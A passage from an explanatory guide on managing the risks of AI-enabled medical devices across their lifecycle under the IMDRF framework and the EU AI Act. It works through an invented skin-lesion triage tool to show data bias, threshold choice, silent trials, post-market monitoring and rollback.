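| Information | Misleading outputs, no explanation of the probability of error | "No referral needed" appears without a warning that about 1 in 785 cleared lesions is a melanoma |
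| Interaction between people and AI | Over-reliance, dismissal, alert fatigue, loss of clinical knowledge | After many false alarms, a doctor starts to ignore "refer" |
| Training and data quality | Bias, drift, labelling errors, unusual inputs | No training photograph shows a mole on tattooed skin |
| Deployment and monitoring | Integration faults, poor version control, changes in a supplier's model | Two practices run different versions, and nobody recorded which one cleared a patient |

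Risks from how people interact with AI may develop slowly, and tests or early use may not reveal them. During the first three steps, the team can only prepare to look for them later.

The groups also overlap. If the archive contains few photographs of dark skin, the shortage is a data quality risk, and the wrong answers it causes are an information risk. A team that recorded these as unrelated risks might fix the wording of the answer without fixing the archive.

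### Planning and design

In the planning step, the team defines the intended purpose, which determines the hazards to look for. Suppose the maker intends the skin-lesion tool for general practitioners who examine pigmented lesions on adults, anywhere except under the nails. The team then has to ask what happens if a doctor photographs a child's lesion, a lesion without pigment or a dark streak under a nail.

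IMDRF recommends involving several disciplines and studying the clinical workflow. For example, a practice nurse might mention that doctors often photograph a patient's whole back, with a dozen moles in one picture. The tool would return one answer, and nobody would know which mole it referred to.

There is no model yet, so the team has to evaluate these hazards with assumed error rates. But many controls take little effort to add at this stage. For example, the designers can make the camera screen accept only one lesion at a time. Making that change after doctors had got used to the tool would be more disruptive.

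The team also decides whether to use AI at all. IMDRF warns that for some medical uses the risks and difficulties of AI may outweigh its benefits, and suggests considering a program based on fixed rules. In the skin-lesion tool, a fixed rule is enough for the sharpness check, but recognising melanomas needs a trained model. IMDRF also suggests a simpler model when users must be able to understand how the model works. Choosing the right kind of model at the start is often more effective than compensating for a poor choice with controls later.

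The team also needs to choose performance measures, acceptance thresholds and statistical methods before collecting data, because these affect which data it must collect. Suppose the maker wants to test the tool on 400 melanomas. The practices in the example see 200 a year, so collecting every lesion from them would take two years. A hospital could supply 400 sooner, but they might be more advanced and easier to recognise, in which case the test would overstate the tool's sensitivity in general practice. If the team realised how many melanomas the test needed only after using most of them for training, it would be under pressure to accept a smaller test.

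The maker also needs to plan monitoring early, since it may depend on features of the software. To find out which cleared patients later had a melanoma, the maker might need each result to carry a code that a clinic can match with its cancer records. If the maker added the code a year after release, it could not trace the 7,850 lesions cleared in that first year. IMDRF also wants the infrastructure to allow a return to an earlier version if something goes wrong.

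The team hands over the intended purpose, the hazards with their initial risk estimates, the acceptance thresholds and a list of the data it needs. If nobody can supply those data, the team has to revise the intended purpose before anyone trains a model.

### What Article 10 requires of the data

Article 10 of the AI Act, which applies to medical devices from August 2028, sets legal requirements for much of the data step. The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the text as amended in July 2026. Paragraph 1 covers training, validation and testing data. "Validation" here means tuning a model, as it does in data science. IMDRF's working group recommends avoiding this usage for medical devices.

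Paragraph 2 lists what the provider's data management must cover. The questions in the table are invented.

| Article 10(2) | Question for the skin-lesion tool |
|---|---|
| Design choices | Does the model need one photograph of each lesion or several? |
| Collection and origin of the data | Did the clinics take the photographs for treatment or for research? |
| Preparation, such as labelling and cleaning | Who decided which photographs were too blurred to keep? |
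| Assumptions about what the data measure | Does "no biopsy" really mean that a lesion was harmless? |
| Availability, quantity and suitability | Are there enough melanomas for both training and testing? |
| Possible biases and measures against them | Which patients are missing, and where could the maker find them? |
| Gaps that prevent compliance | What will the maker do if it can't find them? |

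The duty to state assumptions might have helped the developers of the algorithm that used costs as a stand-in for illness, since they would have had to write that assumption down.

When searching for bias, the maker must pay particular attention to outputs that influence later inputs. Suppose doctors order biopsies only for lesions that the tool refers. The ten melanomas it clears each year then enter the archive as harmless moles. If the maker retrains the model on that archive, the model learns to clear similar melanomas.

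Under paragraph 3, the data must suit the intended purpose and represent the intended patients well enough. They must also be complete and free of errors "to the best extent possible". The Commission's short summary of the article omits this qualification and calls for data free of errors, which no large archive could achieve. Paragraph 4 requires the data to reflect the setting in which people will use the system. A maker that sells to general practices would therefore need photographs taken with ordinary phones in ordinary consulting rooms. If the provider doesn't train a model, paragraph 6 limits these duties to the test data.

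To check for bias, the maker may need sensitive information such as ethnic origin. The July 2026 amendments moved the rule on using such data from paragraph 5 to a new Article 4a. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act Processing of special categories of personal data*, providers of high-risk systems may use it only exceptionally, to the extent strictly necessary, and only if they can't check for bias effectively with other data, including synthetic data.

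### Representative data and enough data

IMDRF wants the data to cover clinical differences, such as age and stage of disease, and technical ones, such as equipment and collection sites. The technical differences matter because a model can learn to recognise the hospital, as the pneumonia study showed.

A representative dataset can still contain too few cases from some groups. If 1% of melanomas in general practice occur on dark skin, a representative test set of 400 melanomas contains only about four such cases.

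The maker could deliberately collect more cases of melanoma on dark skin. Suppose the test contains 300 melanomas on light skin and 100 on dark skin, and the model catches 288 (96%) and 80 (80%) of them. The combined sensitivity in the test is 92%, but if only 2% of melanomas in practice occur on dark skin, the expected overall sensitivity is 95.7%. The maker should report the 80% next to the 95.7%, because the overall figure alone would hide the test's most important finding, the model's lower sensitivity on dark skin.

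Where adequate representation isn't reasonably achievable, IMDRF recommends telling users about the gap and taking other measures, such as cautious labelling or extra tests at local sites. These measures help only if a doctor can act on them, so a warning that the tool is unreliable on dark skin should also state what to do with the patient.

### Labels, test data and synthetic photographs

Errors in labels can affect both what a model learns and how it scores in testing. The data quality recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu explicitly includes labels in the requirement. Suppose a test set contains 400 melanomas, but the experts who labelled it mistook 20 of them for harmless moles. The model learned from the same experts' labels and classifies all 20 as harmless too. It flags 361 of the other 380 melanomas, so the measured sensitivity is 95%. The true figure is 361 out of 400, or about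 90%. More photographs labelled by the same experts would not reveal the difference. The maker would need better evidence, such as biopsies or a year of follow-up.

Data cleaning also affects risk. If the team removes blurred photographs from the archive, it should expect doctors to take blurred photographs too, and plan the sharpness check accordingly. IMDRF wants such findings to inform the choice of controls. It also recommends defining the cleaning rules in advance and tracing where each record came from.

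The AI Act defines test data as data for an independent evaluation of the system before it goes on the market (Springlex, *Article 10 Data and data governance*). Duplicates can undermine that independence. If a team merges a hospital's archive with a dermatologist's and both contain the same image of a patient's mole, one copy may end up in the training set and the other in the test set. Repeated use can also undermine independence, so IMDRF suggests tracking how often people use a dataset and retiring it early if they overuse it.

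To get more training data, developers can rotate existing photographs, change their brightness or generate synthetic ones. IMDRF accepts that synthetic data may help with rare diseases and privacy, but doubts that it can adequately replace human data in validation studies. The maker of the skin-lesion tool, for example, could digitally darken photographs of light skin. The model might then perform better on darker backgrounds, but melanomas on dark skin occur relatively more often on the palms and soles, and darkening a picture of a back would not teach the model to recognise those. Testing on darkened pictures could also make the problem appear solved when it was not. These limitations would be a good argument that synthetic data is inadequate here and that Article 4a allows the maker to use sensitive data.

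IEC 62304 has no process for any of this work. IEC's *Artificial intelligence enabled medical devices* (2026), a new specification on data management, helps fill the gap. It covers data from planning and acquisition to decommissioning, including labelling, bias and versions.

At the end of the data step, the model builders receive training and tuning data, a record of how the team prepared them, and a list of known gaps. Each gap also goes into the risk management file as a possible cause of wrong answers. Someone other than the model builders should keep the test data.

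### Building on someone else's model

In the third step, the developers choose a type of model, train it and tune it. The main hazards here are overfitting, in which a model learns accidental details of its training data, and poor performance for some patients. IMDRF suggests avoiding unnecessary complexity, which may reduce both the risks and the amount of data needed. A model that nobody can explain may need more clinical evaluation before clinicians trust it.

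Many developers start from a general-purpose model that another company trained. IMDRF recommends checking the supplier, the model's version history, how often it changes and how long the supplier will support it. A general-purpose model's training data typically do not represent the intended patients. Further training on suitable photographs can reduce this problem, and the manufacturer may also need to add human oversight and limit what the model can do.

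Updates to a supplier's model are a particular danger. If the skin-lesion tool sends photographs to a model on the supplier's server, its answers could change overnight even though the maker has not changed its own code. Controls could include a contract that guarantees a fixed version and a daily test in which the maker runs the same set of photographs through the system.

In the United States, it is unsettled how to divide responsibility for an underlying model that the device maker doesn't control. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, an August 2026 discussion paper, is not guidance and sets no requirements. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency asks how its expectations should apply in this situation. One idea is to let the FDA hold a file on such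 a model. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to demonstrate safety itself (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

### Choosing a threshold by expected harm

A missed diagnosis and a false alarm can do very different amounts of harm. For this reason, Haimerl and Reich (2025) argue in *Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices* that it is not enough to compare models by how often they are right, as developers usually do. They examined 30 recent papers on medical models that sort cases into two classes and found that most did not account for this difference in harm. The sample was small and included only free articles in English, so it indicates common practice but does not give a precise rate.

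Haimerl and Reich include the expected harm in the measure of performance. The manufacturer counts each type of error, multiplies it by a weight and adds the results. For the skin-lesion tool, the formula could be:

expected harm = r × missed melanomas + needless referrals

Here r is the number of needless referrals that would be as bad as one missed melanoma. Suppose lowering the model's referral threshold raises sensitivity from 95% to 97.5% and reduces specificity from 80% to 70%. Missed melanomas would fall from 10 to 5, and needless referrals would rise from 1,960 to 2,940. That is 980 more needless referrals to catch five more melanomas, or 196 for each.

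| Setting | Missed melanomas | Needless referrals | Harm if r = 100 | Harm if r = 196 | Harm if r = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 80% | 10 | 1,960 | 2,960 | 3,920 | 11,960 |
| 97.5% and 70% | 5 | 2,940 | 3,440 | 3,920 | 7,940 |

The lower threshold is better only if r, the harm of a missed melanoma relative to that of a needless referral, is more than 196. A team that chose by accuracy would keep the original threshold whatever the value of r, because accuracy falls from 80.3% to 70.6% at the lower one. If r is really 1,000 but the team assumes 100, it will keep the original threshold, and the expected harm will be 51% higher than at the lower one. Haimerl and Reich found that a tenfold change in this ratio could increase the overall risk by up to 196%, though the effect will often be smaller.

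The formula can also compare different models. Suppose a compressed version of the model, small enough to run on a phone, has 94% sensitivity and 85% specificity. It misses 12 melanomas and causes 1,470 needless referrals. The compressed model has the lowest expected harm of the three options when r is below 210, and the larger model with the lower threshold is best when r is above 210. The larger model at its original threshold is never the best choice, which is hard to see from the percentages.

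The data can't determine r, so someone still has to choose it. The team can describe the choice in terms of patients. If ten missed melanomas lead to serious harm for two patients, as in the earlier example, five fewer misses would spare about one patient a year. If one needless referral in 500 ended with an infected biopsy wound, the 980 extra referrals would cause about two infections, besides the worry and lost time. Doctors and patients can discuss that comparison more easily than a ratio of 196. The discussion is best held before the developers know which model wins.

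A single weight can also be too simple, because a referral uses up only an appointment until the dermatology clinic is full, after which each extra one also delays another patient. If the clinic can see 50 referred patients a week, or 2,600 a year, it can handle the 2,150 referrals at the original threshold but not the 3,135 at the lower one. After a year at the lower threshold, 535 people would be waiting, some of them with melanomas, and the queue would be nearly 11 weeks long.

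The best threshold also depends on where doctors use the tool. In a specialist clinic where 1,000 of 10,000 lesions are melanomas, the same change would find 25 more melanomas and cause 900 more needless referrals, or 36 for each extra melanoma found. With r at 100, the specialist clinic should use the lower threshold but the general practices should not, so if a manufacturer sells both the same fixed setting, it will be wrong for one of them.

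The developers make this choice using the tuning data, not the test data. They should also calculate the harm separately for groups such as patients with dark skin. They then give the testers the model, its threshold, the reasons for choosing both, and the model's known weaknesses.

### Language models and the "Walking Backward" argument

So far the risk work has moved from a fixed purpose to hazards and controls. Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2025) argue in *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* that this order works badly for large language models, which generate text in reply to almost any written request (a prompt).

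Onitiu and colleagues imagine a tool that reads chest X-rays and patient notes. Its maker intends it to help general practitioners refer patients aged 40 to 85 with suspected lung cancer. One doctor asks it to look for lung cancer, and another asks it to rule out a lung abscess. The tool responds to both requests. According to the researchers, the second request introduces a new intended use, so the maker's risk analysis no longer covers what the tool does.

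Risk controls have a similar problem. Suppose the tool sometimes adds symptoms of pneumonia that aren't in the patient's notes. The maker can train it on human ratings of its answers, which may discourage obvious falsehoods. This error is less obvious because the tool describes pneumonia correctly, but this patient may not have it. Onitiu and colleagues add that the maker can't estimate how often the tool will invent symptoms and must rank these errors by severity alone. Assuming the worst makes the tool look unusable, while assigning a low severity underestimates the danger. Monitoring after release may also miss the problem, because there is no clear line between a malfunction and an ordinary answer.

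They propose that the maker first explore what the model can do within a particular language task, such as answering questions. The maker would work out which questions the model handles well, how users should phrase them, which errors remain after controls and what could change in use. It would then base the intended purpose on these findings.

A prompt can't change the intended purpose, because under the MDR that depends on what the manufacturer claims. The question about an abscess would be foreseeable misuse, which the existing process already covers. Onitiu and colleagues blur the distinction between intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. But the manufacturer still has to foresee the misuse, and users can type an unlimited number of questions into a text box.

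The maker can avoid much of this difficulty by replacing the open text box with a fixed menu of questions. Suppose the skin-lesion tool gains a language model that explains its results. In an open text box, a doctor could ask whether a referral can wait until the patient returns from a six-week holiday. If the doctor can only choose from five questions, such as "How should I retake this photograph?", the maker can analyse and test each one in the usual order. WSGR (2026) describes the risk framework in the FDA's discussion paper as specific to each function, which would suit such a design. However, doctors would lose the flexibility that makes language models attractive.

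The claim about unknown probabilities also seems too strong. A maker can run the tool on 1,000 sets of patient notes and count the invented symptoms. If there are none, the true rate is probably below about 0.3% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). With 10,000 uses a year, up to 30 patients could still be affected, but the maker can use that estimate. It holds only for prompts similar to those tested, so the objection remains valid for an open text box.

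Another reply is that the device rules already require an iterative process, and a team can explore a model before settling its purpose. Onitiu and colleagues accept most of this and describe their method as a complement to the MDR's process. Their method would mainly add a task to the planning step. This task creates a risk, because a maker could explore 50 uses, pick the one with the best result and present that result as evidence. To prevent this, the maker would have to fix the purpose and the acceptance thresholds after exploring, then test the tool on new cases.

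Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, reports that the US FDA also lists uncertain limits of intended use among the risks of generative AI. The agency thinks the range of inputs and outputs may be too large for the usual tests. It is considering a competence assessment, loosely based on how doctors qualify, with standard tests followed by clinical confirmation.

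Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that the FDA would still evaluate the finished device on its intended use, and that the proposed assessment is essentially verification and validation under new names. This suggests that makers can keep the forward order. But Lenz also criticises the proposal for not explaining how makers should write the design requirements that determine the acceptance criteria. Onitiu and colleagues offer a way to start on those requirements, though they illustrate it only with an imaginary device.

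The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the US market used generative AI in a regulated way, so the FDA has no authorised generative AI device on which to compare the two approaches.

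## Risk work from testing to retirement

When the developers hand over the skin-lesion model, many of the numbers in its risk management file are still estimates. In the five remaining steps of IMDRF's draft framework, the maker replaces these estimates with measurements, first in tests and then in clinics.

### Testing the model, then the device

The fourth step, verification and validation, treats the model and the device that contains it separately, because one model can produce different outputs. In an IMDRF example, a thermometer could show a temperature in degrees, a category such as "fever", or just "positive" or "negative". An error of 0.2 degrees hardly matters in the first version but could turn a fever into a "negative" in the last.

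| Test | Question for the skin-lesion tool |
|---|---|
| External validation of the model | Does it recognise melanomas in photographs from clinics that supplied no training data? |
| Robustness tests | What happens with glare, hair or a deliberately altered photograph? |
| Verification of the device | Does the finished tool meet its written requirements, such as rejecting blurred photographs? |
| Usability tests | Do doctors understand the two answers and notice the warnings? |
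| Clinical evaluation | Do the right patients get referrals when doctors use the tool? |

A model can do well in the first test even if the device adds little in the last. Suppose the model flags 190 of 200 patients with melanoma. In a clinical study of the same patients, doctors using the tool send home ten of the 190 it flagged but refer two of the ten it cleared, so they refer 182 patients, or 91%. If doctors working alone would have referred 176, the tool has led to only six more referrals. IMDRF therefore recommends considering studies that assess clinicians and software together when a device supports a clinician's decision.

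For a device that treats patients, accuracy may matter less than the outcome. For example, a study of a system that sets insulin doses might mainly measure whether patients' blood sugar improves.

### A pass overall and a failure on darker skin

Before the test, the maker of the skin-lesion tool decides that the whole 95% confidence interval for sensitivity must lie above 90%. The test set contains 200 melanomas, 40 of them on darker skin. These figures are invented.

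| Patients | Melanomas found | Sensitivity | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 190 of 200 | 95% | 91.0% to 97.3% | Pass |
| Lighter skin | 158 of 160 | 98.8% | 95.6% to 99.7% | Pass |
| Darker skin | 32 of 40 | 80% | 65.2% to 89.5% | Fail |

The tool passes overall because most of the melanomas in the test are on lighter skin. On darker skin, the whole interval lies below 90%, so the failure is unlikely to be due to chance.

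Forty melanomas are also too few to confirm reliably that a model is good. Finding 39 of the 40 would still fail, because the interval would start at 87.1%. Only a perfect score would pass, and a model with a true sensitivity of 95% would get one just 13% of the time. With 200 melanomas on darker skin, the same model would pass about 70% of the time.

After the failure on darker skin, the team could return to the second step, collect more photographs of melanomas on darker skin, and retrain the model. The team would then need new test photographs, because developers who know which eight melanomas the model missed could tune the next version to find them. The team could instead return to planning and narrow the intended purpose to exclude darker skin, but patients with darker skin would then have no tool.

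### Silent trials

The maker can run a silent trial, like the one in London breast screening, before doctors see the tool's answers. The trial shows how well the tool works with ordinary photographs, records and networks, without exposing anyone to a wrong answer.

*Surfacing best practices for AI software development and integration in healthcare* (Sendak, Vidal and colleagues, 2023) summarises nine reports from seven institutions in four countries. Two describe changes to a model after a silent trial. The Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto tested a model that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys have an obstruction. The team first checked how well the model worked on new patients, then retrained it because the data had shifted, and ran a second silent stage with the new version. St Michael's Hospital, also in Canada, adapted its early-warning model to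 a high-sensitivity troponin test, a blood test for heart damage.

A team at the University of Wisconsin spent 15 months modifying a fall-prediction model as it moved from research data to the hospital's own records and then into use. The teams reported on their own projects, and a hospital whose project had failed would have had less reason to contribute.

For the skin-lesion tool, a three-month silent trial would cover about 2,500 lesions, including 50 melanomas. The team could measure the referral rate to within about 1.6 percentage points, but 50 melanomas are too few to measure sensitivity well. If the tool flagged 47 of them, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity would run from 84% to 98%. The team would also have to wait months for some of the diagnoses.

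IMDRF also mentions silent testing as a way to assess usability. It can show whether taking the photographs fits into a ten-minute appointment, but not whether doctors would misunderstand the answers, because they never see them. The maker therefore still needs usability tests in which doctors see the answers.

The team should also decide in advance what to do when the silent tool flags a lesion and the doctor sends the patient home. Telling the doctor would change the patient's care, which the trial is not meant to affect, but saying nothing could leave a melanoma untreated. One compromise is for a dermatologist outside the practice to review these disagreements weekly and call back any patient who seems to be in danger.

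### Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable

At the end of testing, the maker decides whether the measured performance is good enough and whether the overall residual risk is acceptable. For a high-risk device, a notified body then reviews the evidence. IMDRF lists three considerations for judging performance: how serious the condition is, whether another check before or after the device can catch its errors, and how directly the output leads to action.

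The second consideration affects the tool's two kinds of error differently. A dermatologist examines every referred patient, so the next step in care corrects most of the 1,960 false alarms. Nobody routinely examines the patients the tool clears. If the practice booked all of them for another check in six weeks, the maker could justify a lower sensitivity.

Repeated use complicates the decision. If a patient had the same harmless mole photographed once a year for five years, and the tool's errors were independent, the chance of at least one needless referral would be 67%, compared with 20% for a single photograph. In practice, the model is likely to make the same error on an unusual mole each time. That would keep the chance of a needless referral below 67%, but a melanoma missed in the first year could easily be missed again in the second.

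### Deployment and local checks

Deployment covers the time between market authorisation and first use. The maker and the site install the device, train the staff, and check whether the assumptions made during development hold at the site. In an example from IMDRF, a hospital's record system labels its data differently than the developers expected. A practice's system might file lesions under the nails as "hand", and the tool would then fail to block them even though its intended purpose excludes them. Correcting the connection solves this problem without repeating an earlier step. But if the practice's rooms are too dark for usable photographs, the maker may have to reconsider where doctors can use the tool.

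For a simple installation, it may be enough to run some of the site's past cases through the device and compare the results with known diagnoses. A more complicated workflow may need a supervised trial period. The maker can also start with a few sites, for example by selling the device to five practices before offering it to a hundred, so that a bad connection affects far fewer patients.

The maker also needs a way to tell whether a fault comes from the model or from ordinary software. If the tool labels an obvious melanoma harmless, the model may have misjudged a good photograph, or the upload software may have shrunk the photograph until the details disappeared, which retraining the model would not fix.

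Some devices can be adapted to a site. IMDRF uses the term customisation when the site chooses a setting, such as a lower referral threshold for a specialist clinic, from a range the maker has already validated. Localisation means retraining the model on the site's own data. This may improve the results, but fifty practices could end up with fifty different models, each with its own errors, and each practice would see too few melanomas to measure them. Where the law allows, a predetermined change control plan can cover both kinds of adaptation. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that IMDRF has finalised a separate document on such plans.

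### What the hospital or practice has to do

A practice that uses the tool will have its own duties as a deployer under Article 26 of the AI Act. They apply from 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, unless the reform of device law removes them first. The first five duties in the table come from Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024) and Blue Note Logic's *Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*. The last, which applies to employers, comes from the European Commission's *Article 26*.

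| Duty | Invented example for a general practice |
|---|---|
| Follow the instructions for use | Do not use the tool on children |
| Assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it | A named doctor can stop the practice from using the tool |
| Ensure suitable input data, as far as the practice controls them | Ask the maker before buying different phones |
| Monitor the system's operation | Notice when it starts to reject more photographs |
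| Report risks and suspend use | Stop using the tool and call the maker if it clears an obvious melanoma |
| Inform affected workers and their representatives | Tell the staff before the tool arrives |

Training is partly a separate duty under Article 4 of the AI Act, which already applies and requires providers and deployers to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. The European Union clarified in its July 2026 amendments that they need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge. For the skin-lesion tool, a useful training session would probably include some melanomas that the tool missed, because a doctor who has seen only its successes has little reason to doubt it.

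A single practice can't be expected to measure the tool's sensitivity. If it photographs 200 lesions a year, about four will be melanomas, and the tool will miss one every five years on average at 95% sensitivity, or one every two and a half years at 90%. But the practice can report strange results and changes in its equipment, so that the maker can combine its reports with those from other practices.

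### The monitoring plan under Article 72

The European Commission's *Article 72* requires the provider to set up a monitoring system in proportion to the technology and its risks. The provider must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse performance data throughout the AI system's life and use them to check whether it still meets the AI Act's requirements, so merely waiting for complaints would not be enough. According to the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, the aim is to find out whether the provider needs to take immediate corrective or preventive action.

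Where relevant, the provider must also study how its system interacts with other AI systems. The European Commission's *Recital 155* includes other devices and software among these. For the skin-lesion tool, that would include appointment software that cancels follow-up visits.

A written monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation. The Commission was supposed to set a template for this plan in binding rules, but since July 2026 it has had to issue guidance with a template instead. Device makers can add the elements the AI Act requires to the monitoring plan they already have under the MDR, provided the protection is equivalent.

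The manufacturer is legally responsible for monitoring, but IMDRF points out that it may depend on clinics for much of the data. Article 72 refers to data that deployers "may" provide. The maker of the skin-lesion tool would be wise to specify in its sales contracts which data the practices will send, how often and in what form.

IMDRF suggests recording inputs, outputs, times, model versions and what users did, as far as privacy law allows. Fimea similarly says that the automatic logs required by the AI Act can support surveillance after sale. Without the version number, the maker could not tell whether the current model or an earlier one had missed a melanoma.

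### Why missed cancers are a slow alarm

Missed melanomas come to light late, and the maker can't rely on biopsy results to measure the tool's sensitivity sooner, because doctors rarely biopsy a lesion that the tool has cleared. Almost all the melanomas in those data would be ones that the tool had flagged, so its measured sensitivity could be close to 100% however many cancers it missed.

Even if the maker learned of every miss immediately, there would be too few to reveal a problem quickly. At 95% sensitivity, the tool misses about 0.8 melanomas a month across all practices. If sensitivity fell to 90%, it would miss about 1.7. The monthly count varies by chance, so the tool could miss none, one or two in a month at either sensitivity.

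| Alarm goes off at | Average time between false alarms at 95% | Average time to detect a fall to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 misses in a month | 19 months | 4 months |
| 4 misses in a month | 8 years | 11 months |

A yearly count would be more reliable. The fall would raise the expected number of misses from 10 to 20, and an alarm at 16 would detect it 84% of the time. By then, however, about ten more patients would have gone home with a melanoma than in a normal year. In practice, late diagnoses would delay the alarm further.

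Counting the melanomas that doctors find among referred patients would hardly help, because the expected number would fall only from 15.8 to 15 a month.

### What the maker can track instead

Some measurements, such as referrals, are available the same day and in larger numbers. Suppose an update makes a popular phone smooth out skin texture, so the model rates every lesion as slightly more harmless. Sensitivity falls to 90%, and specificity rises from 80% to 84%. Referrals drop from about 179 a month to 146. Without the update, they would usually vary by chance between 156 and 202. An alarm set for fewer than 156 referrals would have about an 80% chance of going off in the first month.

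The referral rate can also mislead. If doctors start to photograph only the lesions they find doubtful, referrals will rise even though the model has not changed. If the model gets worse only on darker skin, the overall rate may barely change. The maker therefore needs several measurements, preferably broken down by site, phone and patient group.

| Measurement | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
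|---|---|---|
| Share of photographs rejected as blurred | New cameras, poor light | Errors on sharp photographs |
| Share of lesions referred | A shift in the model's scores | Changes that affect only a small group |
| Results on a fixed set of photographs, run daily | An accidental change in the software | Changes in patients or cameras |
| How often doctors overrule the tool | Distrust, or errors that doctors recognise | Errors that doctors accept |
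| Melanomas later found in cleared patients | Sensitivity itself | Recent changes |

The maker can use the first four measurements to decide where to look for missed cancers, but none of them shows how many the tool misses. After the drop in referrals, for instance, a dermatologist could re-examine some recently cleared patients. Choosing them at random would be inefficient, since a random tenth of the 7,850 lesions cleared in a normal year would include only about one of the ten missed melanomas. If five of the ten were among the 785 cleared lesions with the highest suspicion scores, re-examining those lesions would find all five.

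The maker of a model that predicts probabilities can divide the number of events that occurred by the number the model predicted. If the model predicted 100 readmissions and 130 happened, the ratio is 1.3. Sendak and colleagues report that researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center used this ratio on a readmission model and a suicide risk model, and found two different patterns of drift. A hospital that has seen one model drift slowly therefore can't assume that the next will do the same.

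More alarms also mean more false ones. With five independent alarms, each with a 5% chance of going off by accident in a given month, at least one would do so in 23% of months. After enough false alarms, a team will stop investigating. The plan should therefore specify who responds to each alarm and which result leads to a warning to the practices, a recheck of patients or a halt.

Generative AI needs some extra monitoring. Its answers can vary from one use to the next, so the maker has to measure their normal variation before it can recognise drift. IMDRF also suggests recording what users type, with privacy safeguards, and sending risky requests to a person for review. If doctors kept asking the skin-lesion tool's language model about rashes, for example, the maker could learn from these records of a misuse it could not detect from accuracy figures for melanomas.

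### Reporting incidents

Some events require a report to the authorities. According to Secure Privacy, the AI Act's general deadlines are 15 days by default, 10 days when somebody has died, and 2 days for widespread or especially severe incidents. Device makers must meet these deadlines only for breaches of fundamental rights.

The tool's specification allows about ten missed melanomas a year, so a single miss does not show that anything has changed. The maker should still retrieve the photograph, the score and the tool's version, because the miss may have a cause that will recur. For example, three misses in a year might look like ordinary errors until someone notices that all three photographs came from the same model of phone.

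### Real-world evaluation and the way back

IMDRF distinguishes monitoring, which is continuous and often automatic, from real-world performance evaluation, in which people design an analysis to answer a specific question. The maker of the skin-lesion tool could match its result codes with cancer records once a year and calculate sensitivity for each patient group. It could also interview doctors. If they often overrule a model that is performing as specified, the problem may lie in the wording, the workflow or the specification. The draft recommends defining triggers for action in advance, such as a lasting decline in an important measure or a large gap between groups.

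Such studies take time. Sendak and colleagues report that auditing two models at Stanford Health Care took 115 hours. Both models predict death and could help staff decide which patients to ask about their wishes for future care. The auditors examined the models' accuracy and the reliability of their predicted probabilities, including for separate groups of patients. At the same rate, a hospital with 30 models would need about 1,700 hours to audit each one once, roughly a working year for one person.

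The results determine how far back the team has to go. The findings in this table are invented.

| Finding | Where the team goes next |
|---|---|
| A new phone smooths skin texture | Data collection for new photographs, then training and testing |
| The tool often misses melanomas on scalps, where hair hides them | Planning, to exclude hairy scalps, then testing |
| Doctors ignore "refer" for patients over 80 | Planning, to find out why and change the message, then testing |

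The model will not change in response to the last two findings, so the team goes from step 7 to step 1 and then straight to step 4, a path that IMDRF describes. The team still has to return to planning because excluding scalps creates a new foreseeable misuse, in which a doctor photographs a scalp anyway. It also has to test whether doctors read the new sentence in the instructions and act on it, since the sentence controls risk only if they do.

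The same path can end in a full re-evaluation that sets a new performance baseline. This makes sense if the patients have changed and the old figures no longer apply. But the maker should keep the original pass mark so that it notices a gradual decline.

### When a change makes a new system

A correction requires a new conformity assessment under *Article 43* of the AI Act if it is a "substantial modification", even if only the current users will receive the modified system. Under *Recital 128*, these modifications include changes that may affect compliance with the Act, such as a new operating system or software architecture, and changes to the intended purpose.

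| Change to the skin-lesion tool | Probably a substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| Correct a spelling mistake in a message | No |
| Retrain for a new phone, as planned and assessed from the start | No |
| Retrain on a new archive without a plan | Yes, if it may affect accuracy or another requirement |
| Sell the tool to patients for use at home | Yes |
| Exclude hairy scalps from the intended purpose | Yes, if read literally |

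In the last row, excluding scalps would make the tool safer, but it would also change the intended purpose, and the recital makes no exception for narrowing that purpose. A maker might be tempted to warn users about scalps instead and leave the official purpose unchanged.

It is also unclear whether the exception for planned changes covers the skin-lesion tool. Article 43 mentions only systems that "continue to learn", which the recital describes as adapting automatically, whereas the tool's developers retrain it by hand. But the AI Act's definition of a substantial modification covers only changes that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, so planned retraining should be exempt whether it is automatic or done by hand. It would be odd to apply stricter rules to a model that people retrain and test than to one that changes by itself. The MDR has its own rules on changes,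 so a manufacturer has to check both laws.

A hospital can also make a substantial modification. If it retrains the tool on its own photographs in a way the maker did not plan, it may become the provider under Article 25 and take on the provider's duties, including risk management. The original maker would then no longer be the provider of that version, but the European Union's 2026 amendments would require it to give the hospital technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The hospital would need this help to manage the risks of a model it did not build.

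### Returning to an earlier version

If an update proves harmful, restoring the previous version is often the quickest control. To support this, IMDRF recommends tracking which version runs at each site. A rollback can fail if the old version no longer works with the practices' phones or record systems, so the maker should test the rollback before it is needed.

Restoring the old version protects only future patients. If a faulty update runs for three weeks, the practices will assess about 577 lesions with it, and at the normal rate the tool will clear 453 of them. The maker could run the stored photographs through the old version and ask the practices to call back the patients whose result changes to "refer". Without the photographs and a record of the versions, the practices would have to contact everyone.

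A rollback also brings back the old version's weaknesses. If the maker had introduced the update because the old model missed many melanomas on darker skin, patients with darker skin would face that risk again. The practices might then refer all of these patients to a dermatologist until a corrected version was ready.

### Withdrawing the tool from use

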